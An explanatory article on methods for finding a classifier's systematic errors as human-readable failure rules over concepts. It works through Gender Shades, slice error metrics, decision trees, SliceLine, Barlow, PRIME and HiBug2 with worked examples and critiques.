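# Finding a Classifier's Systematic Errors with Rules over Concepts

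## What a rule about a classifier's errors says

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into those with and without a traffic light, or emails into wanted and unwanted. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from examples with known answers. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of a test set that it sorts correctly. Systematic errors are mistakes concentrated on one kind of input, while other mistakes have nothing visible in common. Researchers have built various methods to find systematic errors and describe them in words that a person can check, often as a short rule such as "errors rise when it is raining and dark".

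The wording of a rule matters because people act on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, describe a company whose self-driving cars miss stop signs in snow. Once its engineers can describe the problem this way, they can gather more photographs from snowy regions or keep the cars out of those regions for now. If the description is false, the company wastes the effort, and the retrained model may get worse on other inputs.

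### What average accuracy hides

A classifier with 95% accuracy could make all its mistakes on one tenth of the test set and be wrong on half of those examples. Its accuracy would be the same if the mistakes were spread evenly across the whole test set.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, documented the best-known case. They tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in the spring of 2017, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the two researchers counted types IV to VI as darker. They then worked out the share of wrong answers for each group:

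| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The classifiers made 21 to 35 mistakes per hundred faces of darker-skinned women, while a buyer who saw only the first column would have expected six to twelve. These women made up 21.3% of the portraits but, by Buolamwini and Gebru's count, between 61% and roughly 72% of the errors.

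Describing the pattern takes both skin type and gender. Face++ erred on 16.5% of all darker faces but got more than 99% of darker-skinned men right, so nearly all of those errors were on women. The cause is less certain. Some of the African parliaments had published poorer photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which matched the European ones in resolution. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru still cautioned that dark skin might only be correlated with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that the companies' training data lacked.

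The three companies released new versions within months, and the gaps narrowed but did not close. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reports a later audit in which Microsoft's service identified gender correctly in 98.22% of the unaltered photographs. The remaining disparities, on pictures of cricketers from the Global North, ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. Other gender classifiers do far worse under unusual conditions. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them on AI-generated faces, and one, InsightFace, was right on only 1.0% of the faces generated as "unhappy" Black women. The image generator may be responsible for some of these errors, since the correct answer was taken to be the gender requested in the prompt.

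Police face matching is a different task, but it shows a similar pattern. In its *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, the Home Office acknowledges that the software used to search Britain's Police National Database was, in limited circumstances, more likely to return wrong people from some demographic groups. The department has since bought a replacement. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* quoted false-match rates of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The testers obtained such figures at a lower accuracy setting, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

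In the broadest recent audit, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) at Sony AI collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people, with labels including pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone, hair, pose and lighting. Across eight tasks, such as face detection, they again found the largest gaps where several attributes met. But the group with the worst results changed with the model. RetinaFace, a face detector, did worst on people with he/him pronouns, African ancestry and fairly light skin, while MTCNN, another face detector, did worst on people with he/him pronouns, European ancestry and darker skin. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about another. RetinaFace's lower accuracy on he/him faces came partly from faces with no visible hair, which in that group often meant baldness. For an engineer repairing the detector,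 "no visible hair" is a more useful description than "men".

All of this depends on someone choosing the attributes beforehand and paying for the labels. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) object to the expense in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, and add that a network may respond to visual features that people would never think to label. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that search for where a classifier fails.

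### Counting the errors in a slice

In this field, a concept is a property of an input that a person can name and check, such as "snow" or "blond hair". Some researchers also require the property to matter to the model's decision. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) cites such a definition, but by default it uses the word for any notion that natural language can describe. The wider sense is more convenient here, because rain is present in a photograph whether or not it affects the classifier's decision.

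A slice is the set of inputs that share a stated concept or combination of concepts. A failure rule is a short combination of concepts, each present or absent, that defines a slice where the classifier errs more often. For example, "rainy and dark" is a failure rule if the classifier does worse on rainy, dark photographs than on other photographs.

Singla and colleagues measure such rules with three quantities. The error rate of a slice is the share of its members that the model gets wrong. Its error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within it. The base error rate is the error rate on the whole set under study. They illustrate the idea with a traffic-light detector that does worse in rain and low light, and invented numbers for such a detector show how the quantities behave. Suppose that 1,000 photographs all contain a traffic light and that the model misses it in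 100 of them:

| Photographs | Number | Missed | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and dark | 80 | 32 | 40% | 32% |
| Rainy, not dark | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 8% |
| Dark, not rainy | 170 | 13 | 7.6% | 13% |
| Neither | 630 | 47 | 7.5% | 47% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

The base error rate is 10%. The rainy, dark slice has an error rate of 40%, and it contains 8% of the photographs but 32% of the misses. Error coverage, the slice's share of all misses, equals the slice's error rate divided by the base error rate, multiplied by its share of the data: 40/10 × 8% = 32%.

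A useful rule needs both a high error rate and good coverage of the misses. Three photographs with glare on the lens, all missed, form a slice with an error rate of 100%, but they account for only 3% of the misses and could easily be a coincidence. "Taken outdoors" might cover 950 photographs and 97% of the misses, but its error rate of 10.2% is so close to the base rate of 10% that nobody learns anything from it. Singla and colleagues therefore rank slices by the product of error rate and error coverage. The glare slice scores 0.03, the outdoor slice about 0.10 and the rainy, dark slice 0.128. The full set of 1,000 photographs scores 0.10, because its coverage is 1, so a slice must score above 0.10 to add anything.

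The product is also higher for the right combination than for its parts. "Rainy" alone matches 200 photographs, 40 of them misses, so its error rate is 20%, its coverage is 40% and its score is 0.08. The model does no worse in rain without darkness than in dry daylight, so a developer who stopped at "rainy" would be wrong to blame rain alone. Similarly, Face++ did no worse on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

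Even a good failure rule is a poor predictor of individual failures. The model finds the traffic light in 48 of the 80 rainy, dark photographs, so predicting failure for every one would be wrong 60% of the time. Singla and colleagues accept this because they want the rules to guide engineers to the important weaknesses, not to forecast each failure.

### Failure rules, decision rules and single predictions

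A decision rule is a combination of concepts that describes when the model predicts a class, rightly or wrongly. One for the traffic-light detector might be "predicts a traffic light when there is a pole with a glowing disc on it". This rule covers both a real signal and an illuminated shop sign on a post, so identifying the errors requires comparing the predictions with the true answers. A failure rule includes that comparison, but it does not explain how the model arrived at its answers.

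A finding by Xiang and colleagues illustrates both a failure rule and a decision rule. They used CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, to classify people's gender. It made the fewest errors when hairstyle fitted the stereotype, and it often misgendered people with he/him pronouns and long hair. "He/him pronouns and long hair" is a failure rule. The decision rule behind it is probably just that long hair pushes the prediction towards female. Pronouns can't be part of the decision rule, because CLIP receives only the picture. If that reading is right, reliance on hair should also produce errors on people with she/her pronouns and short hair, so one decision rule would give rise to two failure rules. An engineer who had only the first failure rule might add photographs of long-haired men to the training set and leave the errors on short-haired women unaddressed.

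Both sorts of rule describe a model's behaviour over many inputs, whereas much of the work on explaining neural networks concerns one prediction at a time. That work usually produces an attribution, which scores the parts of an input by their influence on the prediction. For a photograph, researchers typically draw the attribution as a heatmap. If the heatmap for a missed traffic light marks the wet road, an engineer has learned something about that photograph but nothing yet about the other 99 misses. Reading many heatmaps takes time, which is Singla and colleagues' main reason for describing the dataset as a whole. However, a description of the dataset cannot explain the prediction for a particular photograph.

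### Embeddings and concept bottleneck models

Two tools recur in the methods that follow. The first is the embedding, the list of numbers that a layer of a neural network, usually a late one, produces from an input such as a photograph. Each list is a point in a space, and inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. Slice discovery methods, which search for high-error slices without being told where to look, often use embeddings. The two that Johnson and colleagues studied, Domino and PlaneSpot, both cluster the points while taking the model's errors into account. Researchers also look for concepts in this space. To find rain, for example, they fit a linear classifier that separates the points for photographs with rain from the points for those without, and treat the direction of separation as the network's representation of rain. Lee and colleagues describe this as the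 standard technique, preferable to matching a concept with a single unit of the network, because networks spread information over many units. Neither use guarantees a concept in the sense above, because points can lie close together for reasons that no person can put into words.

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts from an image, such as "rain: 0.9, dark: 0.8, lit lamp: 0.3", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can see whether a mistake began with a misjudged concept or with the step from concepts to class. The design usually requires training images with concept labels and a list of concepts complete enough for the task. It is also prone to leakage, which Lee and colleagues call a well-known weakness. During training, the concept scores may come to carry information that improves accuracy but is unrelated to the concepts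 they are named after. The "rain" score then no longer represents only rain, and an explanation in terms of rain is not faithful, meaning that it does not match how the model reached its output.

### Four approaches and three disputes

One way to find rules is to have a person or another model mark every test image for a list of concepts, then have a program search for combinations with a raised error rate. Barlow, an early example by Singla and colleagues, uses visual features from a second network instead of hand-made labels. A rival approach clusters the errors in an embedding and describes the groups afterwards, so nobody has to guess the relevant concepts in advance. Other researchers prefer to identify failures from the concepts that the classifier itself computes, most directly in a concept bottleneck model. Still others take one mistake at a time, work out its cause, and then look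 for the same cause elsewhere.

They differ on three questions. One is whether a rule found by searching reflects a real pattern or just chance. With 20 concepts, each present or absent, there are 760 possible two-concept rules, and some will show a high error rate by chance. Starting from groups has the same problem, because the clustering is also a search for errors.

Another question is whether the named concepts cause the errors. If most of the rainy, dark photographs come from one city with unusual signals, for example, more pictures of rain from other cities will not help. Methods that work from the classifier's own concepts have an advantage here, provided those concepts mean what their names suggest.

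The last is whether people who read a diagnosis draw correct conclusions from it. This is the greatest concern for methods that show images and leave the reader to describe the error. Someone who looks through twenty images of stop signs that the model missed may write down "snow" when the actual cause is low winter sun.

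## Fitting rules directly to a model's errors

The most direct way to get failure rules is to fit a second, much smaller model to the classifier's mistakes. A developer marks whether the classifier got each test input right or wrong, lists the concepts present in the input, and trains the second model to predict the mark from the concepts. If the second model is small enough to read, it amounts to a set of failure rules.

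This approach has three important advantages. It needs only the classifier's answers, the correct answers and a table of concepts, so it works as well on a closed commercial service as on a network the developer built. It also searches for errors directly, whereas an explanation of how a classifier works may cover behaviour that never causes errors. Most importantly, the rule itself defines the slice, so anyone who reads "rainy and dark" can collect the rainy, dark photographs, including new ones, and count the mistakes. A method that groups the errors first must then name each group, and the name may not fit.

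The small model is usually a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each step, the algorithm that builds the tree tries every concept and keeps the one that best separates mistakes from correct answers. With the invented traffic-light photographs, it would split by rain first, because the detector misses 20% of the signals in rain and 7.5% otherwise. It would then split the rainy photographs by darkness, because the detector misses 40% of the signals in the dark ones and 6.7% in the rest. Each end point of a tree is a leaf, and the answers that lead to it form a rule. One leaf of this tree contains the 80 rainy, dark photographs.

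### Trees over crowdsourced descriptions

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, applied the idea to a program that writes captions for photographs. They took 1,000 images from a public collection and paid crowd workers to correct a list of the objects and activities in each image. Each word on the corrected lists became a concept that was either present in an image or absent from it. Workers also judged whether each caption was good enough to describe the image to a visually impaired person, and they accepted 57.8% of the captions.

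A single tree fitted to all the images predicted the workers' verdict correctly for 59.7% of images, barely better than the 57.8% from always guessing "satisfactory". Nushi and colleagues' method, Pandora, therefore sorts the images into topics by the objects in them and fits a separate tree to each topic. With 30 topics, accuracy rose to 75.6% on images not used to fit the trees.

Part of that gain comes from knowing the topic, since the workers accepted every caption in the vegetable topic but only 58.6% in the kitchen topic. The tree added a good deal more in some topics, such as kitchens, where it was correct on 76.7% of the images. In others, such as trains, it did no better than a constant guess. These figures are rough because a topic contained only about 33 images on average.

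One leaf of the kitchen tree had a high failure rate for images in which someone was standing. The tree did not show the reason, which Nushi and colleagues found by looking at the images. The workers thought "standing" was too vague and preferred captions that mentioned a specific activity, such as cooking.

They also tried replacing the crowd's words with those reported by the captioning program's object detector. In the baseball topic, most captions were wrong when the detector reported a kite. The detector also reported a cat in 20% of all images, though only 3.8% contained one. Trees built on these reports were at least as accurate as those built on the crowd's descriptions (78.6% when fitted by topic). The reports need no human labeling, so a program could use the trees to warn of a likely failure while it runs. However, "the detector reports a cat" describes the state of the program,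 so nobody could use it to decide which photographs to collect.

### SliceLine's search over combinations

Failure rules taken from a tree cannot describe overlapping slices, because each input falls into exactly one leaf. This is a drawback if a detector has trouble with both rain and dirty windscreens and some photographs show both. Trees also tend to leave out a concept correlated with one they have already used, as Nushi and colleagues warn. For example, a tree that splits on "rainy" might never use "wet road" below that split, even if "wet road" described the problem better.

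Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, avoid both problems by searching the combinations themselves. Their program takes a table in which each column has a limited number of values, together with the model's error on each row. It returns the combinations with the highest scores, and these may overlap. The score is

score = α × (error rate ÷ base error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (size of whole set ÷ size of slice − 1)

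The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The user balances them with a weight α between 0 and 1. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0 and contain at least 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.

With α = 0.5, the default in Sagadeeva and Boehm's algorithm, SliceLine would report nothing, because no slice can score above 0. At this setting, the score is half the difference between two ratios: the slice's error rate divided by the base error rate, and the size of the whole set divided by the size of the slice. The first ratio can't exceed the second. For example, a slice with a tenth of the data can have at most ten times the base error rate, which it reaches when it contains every error. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the setting as balanced, saying that a slice with twice the error rate and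 half the size of another gets the same score. But doubling the error rate and halving the size doubles both ratios, so a negative score falls twice as far below 0.

Most of the paper's experiments use α = 0.95, and there the formula works. For the rainy, dark photographs, the error rate is 4 times the base rate and the whole set is 12.5 times the size of the slice, so the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 11.5 = 2.28. The table gives the other slices from the traffic-light example, with the product of error rate and error coverage that Singla and colleagues use:

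| Slice | Photographs | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.5 | Error rate × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and dark | 80 | 40% | 2.28 | −4.25 | 0.128 |
| Rainy | 200 | 20% | 0.75 | −1.50 | 0.080 |
| Dark | 250 | 18% | 0.61 | −1.10 | 0.081 |
| Outdoors | 950 | 10.2% | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.099 |
| Glare on the lens | 3 | 100% | −8.07 | −161.67 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

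Both measures rank "rainy and dark" first if α is high enough. The uninformative "outdoors" beats "rainy" on the product but scores close to zero in SliceLine.

The main obstacle is the number of possible rules. A rule can require each concept to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so twenty concepts allow nearly 3.5 billion rules. SliceLine can skip most of them because adding a condition to a rule never increases the number of examples or errors in the slice. The error rate can still rise, as it does from "rainy" to "rainy and dark", so SliceLine does not abandon a concept just because its error rate is mediocre. Instead, it uses the two counts to calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach. The rainy photographs include 40 misses, so the best conceivable slice within them would contain only those 40 misses. That slice would score 7.35, so SliceLine keeps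 searching within the rainy photographs.

Now suppose that only five of the detector's 100 misses show snow. At α = 0.95, a slice needs more than 5.3% of all the errors (0.05 ÷ 0.95) to score above 0, however small it is. No combination that includes snow can reach that share, so SliceLine discards them all without checking any more photographs. Once it has found as many good slices as the user asked for, it also drops any combination whose best possible score is below the lowest score among those slices.

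This search is exact within the limits that the user sets, whereas SliceLine's predecessor, Slice Finder, stops when it has found enough slices. SliceLine is also fast. In one day of click records from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million column values were common enough to keep, and SliceLine examined rules of up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines. Correlated columns make the search much harder, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on census and forest-cover data.

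### Barlow and images without labels

SliceLine needs a table of features, which photographs don't have. Barlow, the method of Singla and colleagues, gets the columns from a second neural network. This network went through adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly altered each image to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network was trained to classify the altered image correctly. Adversarial training tends to produce internal features that people can recognise when visualised, which is rarely true of ordinary networks. Barlow passes each test image through the second network and takes its embedding, here 2,048 numbers that each measure how strongly one feature is present.

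Barlow then analyses one class at a time, for the same reason that Pandora works by topic. If the developer groups images by true label, such as all real purses, the errors are purses that the classifier missed. If the developer groups them by prediction, such as everything the classifier called a purse, the errors are false alarms. Within a group, Barlow calculates the mutual information between each feature and the errors, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier was wrong. It keeps the top 20 features and fits a tree to them with at most three questions in a row, because people can't keep long rules in mind.

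A leaf becomes a failure rule if its error rate and error coverage are high enough. Singla and colleagues mostly required an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the group's base error rate, and coverage of more than 20% of the group's errors. A rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641" doesn't explain what the feature is, so Barlow also displays the images in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to exaggerate it. A person looks at these and names the feature. Singla and colleagues tested this step with crowd workers and engineers, most of whom could describe most of the features.

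### Scoring a tree by its leaves

Feature 1456 seems to represent a buckle. Its published rates correspond to 1,300 photographs of purses, of which a standard network misclassified 401, a base error rate of 0.3085. The buckle feature was weak in 615 of the photographs, and the network misclassified 257 of those, giving an error rate of 0.4179 and an error coverage (the share of all errors) of 0.6409. The network misclassified 144 of the other 685, a rate of 0.210.

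Neither leaf has an error rate above 50%, so the usual measures of a tree's predictions would give this one no credit. Singla and colleagues therefore score trees by the average leaf error rate, or ALER. It is the sum, over all the leaves, of error rate times error coverage:

0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.210 × 0.3591 = 0.2678 + 0.0755 = 0.3433

ALER averages, over all errors, the error rate of the leaf each error falls in, so at least one leaf must have an error rate that high. If every leaf has the same error rate, the tree is uninformative and its ALER equals the base error rate. Singla and colleagues therefore report the difference between the two, which here is a modest 0.3433 − 0.3085 = 0.0348. For baseballs, a single feature that looks like the stitching separates the errors far better. Among images without it, the error rate is 30.3%, compared with 10.7% overall, and these images include 97%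 of the missed baseballs. The ALER is 0.2948, almost three times the base rate.

Barlow measures ALER on the same images it uses to build the tree, and splitting a leaf can never lower ALER on those images. This makes ALER less useful for comparing trees. Singla and colleagues found that deeper trees score better, but measuring ALER this way guaranteed some improvement.

Their best-known false-alarm rule concerns Rhodesian Ridgebacks, a breed of dog. Of the images that the standard network labelled as Ridgebacks, 20.9% showed something else. This rose to 31.8% among images where the feature for a dog collar was weak, and those images accounted for 45.6% of the false alarms. Singla and colleagues class the collar as a spurious correlation, a feature that tends to occur with the class but has nothing to do with it, and suggest adding images of Ridgebacks without collars to the training data.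 They class buckles differently, because buckles are part of many purses but the network relies on them too heavily, and suggest masking them in training images.

Barlow canndistinguish these cases. If a collar made the network more likely to answer "Ridgeback", many of the false alarms would probably be other dogs wearing collars. But only about 16% of the images with a collar were false alarms. A developer can still use the collar rule to decide which of the network's Ridgeback labels to distrust, but the rule is weak evidence that the network uses collars.

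### How often Barlow finds a rule

Singla and colleagues ran Barlow on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class they took the leaf with the highest product of error rate and coverage and checked whether it passed both thresholds. They did this for the standard network and for the adversarially trained one that supplied the features:

| Classifier under study | Questions in a row | Classes with a valid rule, grouped by true label | Grouped by prediction |
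|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Standard | up to 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Adversarially trained | up to 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

Missed objects were easier to describe than false alarms in every row. The fall from 97.7% to 89.9% probably comes from the counting method. A deeper tree divides the errors among smaller leaves, so the top leaf may no longer contain 20% of them.

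The results are impressive, but they describe errors on ImageNet's training images. Singla and colleagues used these because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. The network may fail differently on images it wasn't trained on. Barlow also chose its rules and measured them on the same images, which makes the percentages look better than they would on a fresh sample.

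### Do shallow trees miss combinations?

A tree is built one split at a time, so it can miss errors that depend on a combination of concepts. A different detector, trained mostly on dry days and wet nights, might miss 4% of the traffic lights in those conditions but 16% on wet days and dry nights. If a test set has 250 photographs of each kind, the error rate is 10% with or without rain, and 10% by day or by night. Splitting on either concept alone doesn't separate higher error rates from lower ones, so the algorithm gains nothing from either split. Barlow can miss the combination for the same reason when it selects the top 20 features, because it ranks each feature on its own. A deeper tree would not help if this selection had already removed both concepts.

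SliceLine would find these slices. "Rainy" has 50 misses, enough to keep it in the search, and at α = 0.95 both "rainy and light" and "dry and dark" score 0.42. This is a good reason to prefer SliceLine to a tree where labelled concepts exist, though it is unclear how often real classifiers fail in such a perfectly balanced way. In the more ordinary case, where each concept raises the error rate a little and the two together raise it a lot, a tree with two or three questions is usually enough. The rise from 59.6% to 90.0% for the standard network suggests that Barlow's trees benefit from the extra questions, although more leaves also mean more chances to pass the thresholds.

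### Do another network's features matter?

Barlow's features come from the adversarially trained network even when a different classifier is being studied. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the features should then be treated as attributes of the data, which the classifier may or may not use.

That is a reasonable defence of a failure rule. A rule such as "the network misses more purses without buckles" can be true whether or not the network represents buckles. The objection is stronger against the repairs, because masking buckles will only help a network that was relying on them. Barlow also shows only that the error rate is higher when a certain number is below 0.3641, and "no buckle" is a person's interpretation of that number. A slice based on crowd workers' labels contains the photographs in which someone saw no buckle, whereas a developer using Barlow would have to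 check a sample of the slice to estimate how many of its purses really lack one.

Studying the adversarially trained network with its own features removes the mismatch, and Barlow then finds rules for more classes (see the table). But that network misclassified 72.8% of the purses, compared with 30.9% for the standard one, and few developers would accept that many more errors to get better descriptions of them.

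### Recent uses and available tools

Researchers now apply the same approach to language models, using properties of a question in place of visual concepts. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ran SliceLine on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In one test, they built a known difficulty into 160 questions about linked tables. The model failed on 65% of the questions that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and on 7.5% of those that needed one. SliceLine found this difficulty. One of its slices, with an error rate of 88%, contained questions that needed the longer lookups and whose relevant rows were not near the end of their tables.

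On two public benchmarks, nobody knows the model's systematic errors in advance. SliceLine returned slices with error rates of 55 to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85 to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. The worst slice combined a shorter text, a question that shared many words with the text, and few named entities. Repantis and colleagues separately tested individual properties with a stricter procedure and confirmed none on either benchmark, though their samples were too small to rule out moderate differences.

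*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses only part of this approach. It trains a model on signals in a coding agent's activity logs to predict when the agent will fail, but it forms its slices by evolutionary search instead of extracting them as rules.

Developers who work with tables can use these methods without writing the code themselves. AutoGluon's *TabularPredictor.explain_classification_errors*, a function in a free machine-learning library, fits a rule-based model to a classifier's errors and prints the rules. Apache's SystemDS software includes SliceLine as a built-in function. DataDome (2022), a company that protects websites from bots, released a Python version, which de Daran (2025) documents in *Sliceline*. All these tools require the columns to exist already, so a developer with a folder of photographs must first find a way to fill in columns such as "rainy" and "dark"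 for each one.

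## Building failure rules from image tags and logical relations

Image-tagging models can fill in those columns with words for what a photograph shows, such as "grass", "night" or "standing". Several research groups have used these models to treat photographs like the rows of a table. They first tag each image, then test combinations of tags against the classifier's errors. They argue for choosing the words first because a slice built from words already has a description.

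### PRIME's search through combinations of tags

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) makes this case most directly. It takes its tags from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), a network trained on captioned images. For a photograph of a fox, RAM might return "orange", "grass", "trees", "walking" and "zoo".

PRIME analyses one class at a time, because a tag can make one class easier to recognise and another harder. Water in the background helps with waterbirds and hurts with landbirds. For each class, PRIME collects all the tags that RAM gave to its images and removes the rare ones, using a cut-off of 50, 100 or 200 depending on the size of the dataset. About 100 tags remain. PRIME then tries every combination of up to four tags, roughly four million per class, and keeps those that meet three conditions:

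- **Size.** At least *s* images of the class have all the tags. Rezaei and colleagues mostly set *s* to 30 or 100.
- **Accuracy drop.** The classifier's accuracy on these images is at least *a* percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. They mostly set *a* to 30.
- **No redundant tag.** Removing any one tag gives a set of images on which accuracy is higher by at least 10 points for a rule with two tags, 5 points for three and 2.5 points for four.

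The last condition keeps the rules short. Without it, a search that found "rainy and dark" would probably also return "rainy, dark and outdoors", which covers nearly the same photographs. But the margin for four tags is weak. In a slice of 30 images, one mistake changes the accuracy by 3.3 points, so a single image can determine whether the fourth tag stays.

The search used by Rezaei and colleagues only combines tags that are present, although they describe their method as testing for the presence or absence of tags. So it could not have found Barlow's rule about purses without buckles.

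### The hanging black ape

One of PRIME's rules concerns apes. The classifier recognised 86.23% of all the ape images, but only 41.88% of those with the tags "black", "hang" and "branch". That drop of 44 points easily passes the 30-point threshold. Rezaei and colleagues then measured the accuracy for each part of the rule on images that they had not used in the search:

| Tags present | Accuracy on new ape images |
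|---|---|
| black | 73.21% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

Removing any tag from the full rule raises accuracy by at least 13 points, so none of the three is redundant. Accuracy falls by about 15 points with each added tag, rather than only when all three occur together, and even the rule with only "black" selects images that are harder to classify than apes in general. Part of the drop for a single tag comes from images that also have the other two, so we can't tell from these figures how much each tag contributes by itself.

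A developer who stopped at "branch" would have found a real but much milder weakness, which is the main argument for searching combinations of tags. Across the three-tag rules for Living17, a collection of 17 kinds of animal, accuracy on new images was 26.8 points below normal when all three tags were present, 17.1 points below when two were, and 8.2 points below when one was.

### Testing the rules on new images

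PRIME found 132 failure rules in Living17's 88,400 images in under five minutes. Of these, 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four. Many of the rules overlap, such as "den" and "den" with "hide" for wolves. The classifier recognised 83.69% of wolf images overall, but only 49.06% of those tagged "den" and 22.22% of those tagged both "den" and "hide".

Some of the published rules don't meet the stated conditions. The list for cats includes the rule "hide" and "stand", with an accuracy of 82.50%, compared with 89.58% for all cats. Rezaei and colleagues don't explain this, so readers should check the accuracy listed beside each rule before relying on it.

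On new images from the same source, about 86% of the Living17 rules still showed a drop of at least 25 points. Rezaei and colleagues ran a similar test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that sorted faces into young and old. About 79% of those rules showed a drop of at least 20 points. The size of the drop in the search images also predicted its size in new images fairly well, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.85 depending on the dataset and thresholds.

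The CelebA experiment is also a useful check because the researchers knew one of the classifier's weaknesses in advance. They had trained it mainly on young women and old men, so it should have done poorly on young men. Its accuracy on young faces was 80% overall. PRIME's rules for young faces included "beard", where accuracy was 32.34%, and both "man" and "sunglasses", where it was 36.11%.

They also tested the rules on artificial images. For each class in Living17, they picked two failure rules and two combinations of tags on which the classifier had made no mistakes. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, and an image generator produced 50 pictures for each caption. They left out butterflies and dogs, which the classifier almost always recognised. They report that, for the remaining classes, the classifier did worse on the pictures made from failure rules.

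This is weaker evidence than the test on new photographs, because the captions add information that the tags lack. The tags "black" and "branch" became a black ape on a tree branch, although RAM may have applied "black" to something else in the picture. The tag "sky" became "a photo of an ape in the sky". The classifier could easily misclassify such a picture for reasons unrelated to the original rule.

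### Comparing tags with embeddings

Rezaei and colleagues compared PRIME with Domino, which groups images and chooses a caption for each group. They used CLIP to score how well each description matched the images in its group. A good description should have a high average score, similar scores across the group, and higher scores for images in the group than for other images of the same class. PRIME did better on all three measures, even though Domino chooses its captions to match the images closely. Some of Domino's captions were useless, such as "a photo of the titanic sinking" for a group of foxes and "a photo of two dogs" for a group of cats.

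The comparison favours PRIME because RAM selects the images in PRIME's slices by the same words that later describe them, so a good match mostly confirms that RAM's and CLIP's outputs agree. The scores also don't measure how many of the classifier's errors each method finds. On CelebA, Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that a different embedding method, with a vocabulary collected by hand, scored slightly better than PRIME, so a carefully chosen vocabulary may matter as much as the order of the steps.

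Their more general argument is that images close together in an embedding often have little in common that a person would name. Each portrait in CelebA has human labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". If CLIP's embedding reflected these attributes well, two portraits with several in common should nearly always be closer together than two random portraits. Rezaei and colleagues measured how often they were further apart:

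| Attributes in common | Further apart than a random pair |
|---|---|
| Any number | 50% |
| At least 3 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 25% |

CLIP's distances are a better guide to shared attributes when images have many in common. In a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, pairs that shared at least 24 were further apart than random pairs only 12% of the time. But a failure rule usually names two to four concepts, and CLIP's distances are only slightly better than chance at identifying images that share so few. A cluster is therefore unlikely to contain all the rainy, dark photographs and no others.

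A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Among the 50 portraits closest to a given one, an average of only 2.9 attributes appeared in at least 80% of them. When the researchers instead chose 50 portraits to share as many attributes as possible, the average was 7.6, so the gap is partly a result of how they chose the second group. Domino also uses the classifier's errors when it forms clusters, so its groups may be more coherent than sets of neighbours. Even so, the distances are a good reason to expect that clusters will be hard to describe in a few words.

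### HiBug2's choice of attributes

PRIME can only combine the words that RAM returns. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) pay more attention to which properties go into the table. They distinguish an attribute, such as "pose", from its possible tags, such as "standing" and "lying down", and give each image one tag for every attribute.

HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, prompted a GPT model with general questions about which attributes the images might have. Chen and colleagues found that such questions mostly produce properties of the main object, such as its colour, rather than of the background. They interviewed engineers and studied common mistakes, and concluded that errors come mainly from the training data and from the task itself. The data may contain a misleading correlation or few examples of a rare case, and the task may involve objects that are small or partly hidden.

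HiBug2 prompts the GPT model for attributes in two ways. To find problems with the data, it gives the model pairs of images and prompts it to describe how they differ. To find inherent difficulties, it uses questions about the task, such as which properties could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes describe the main object, the background and the whole image. Whole-image attributes include lighting, noise and resolution, which a list of visible objects would leave out.

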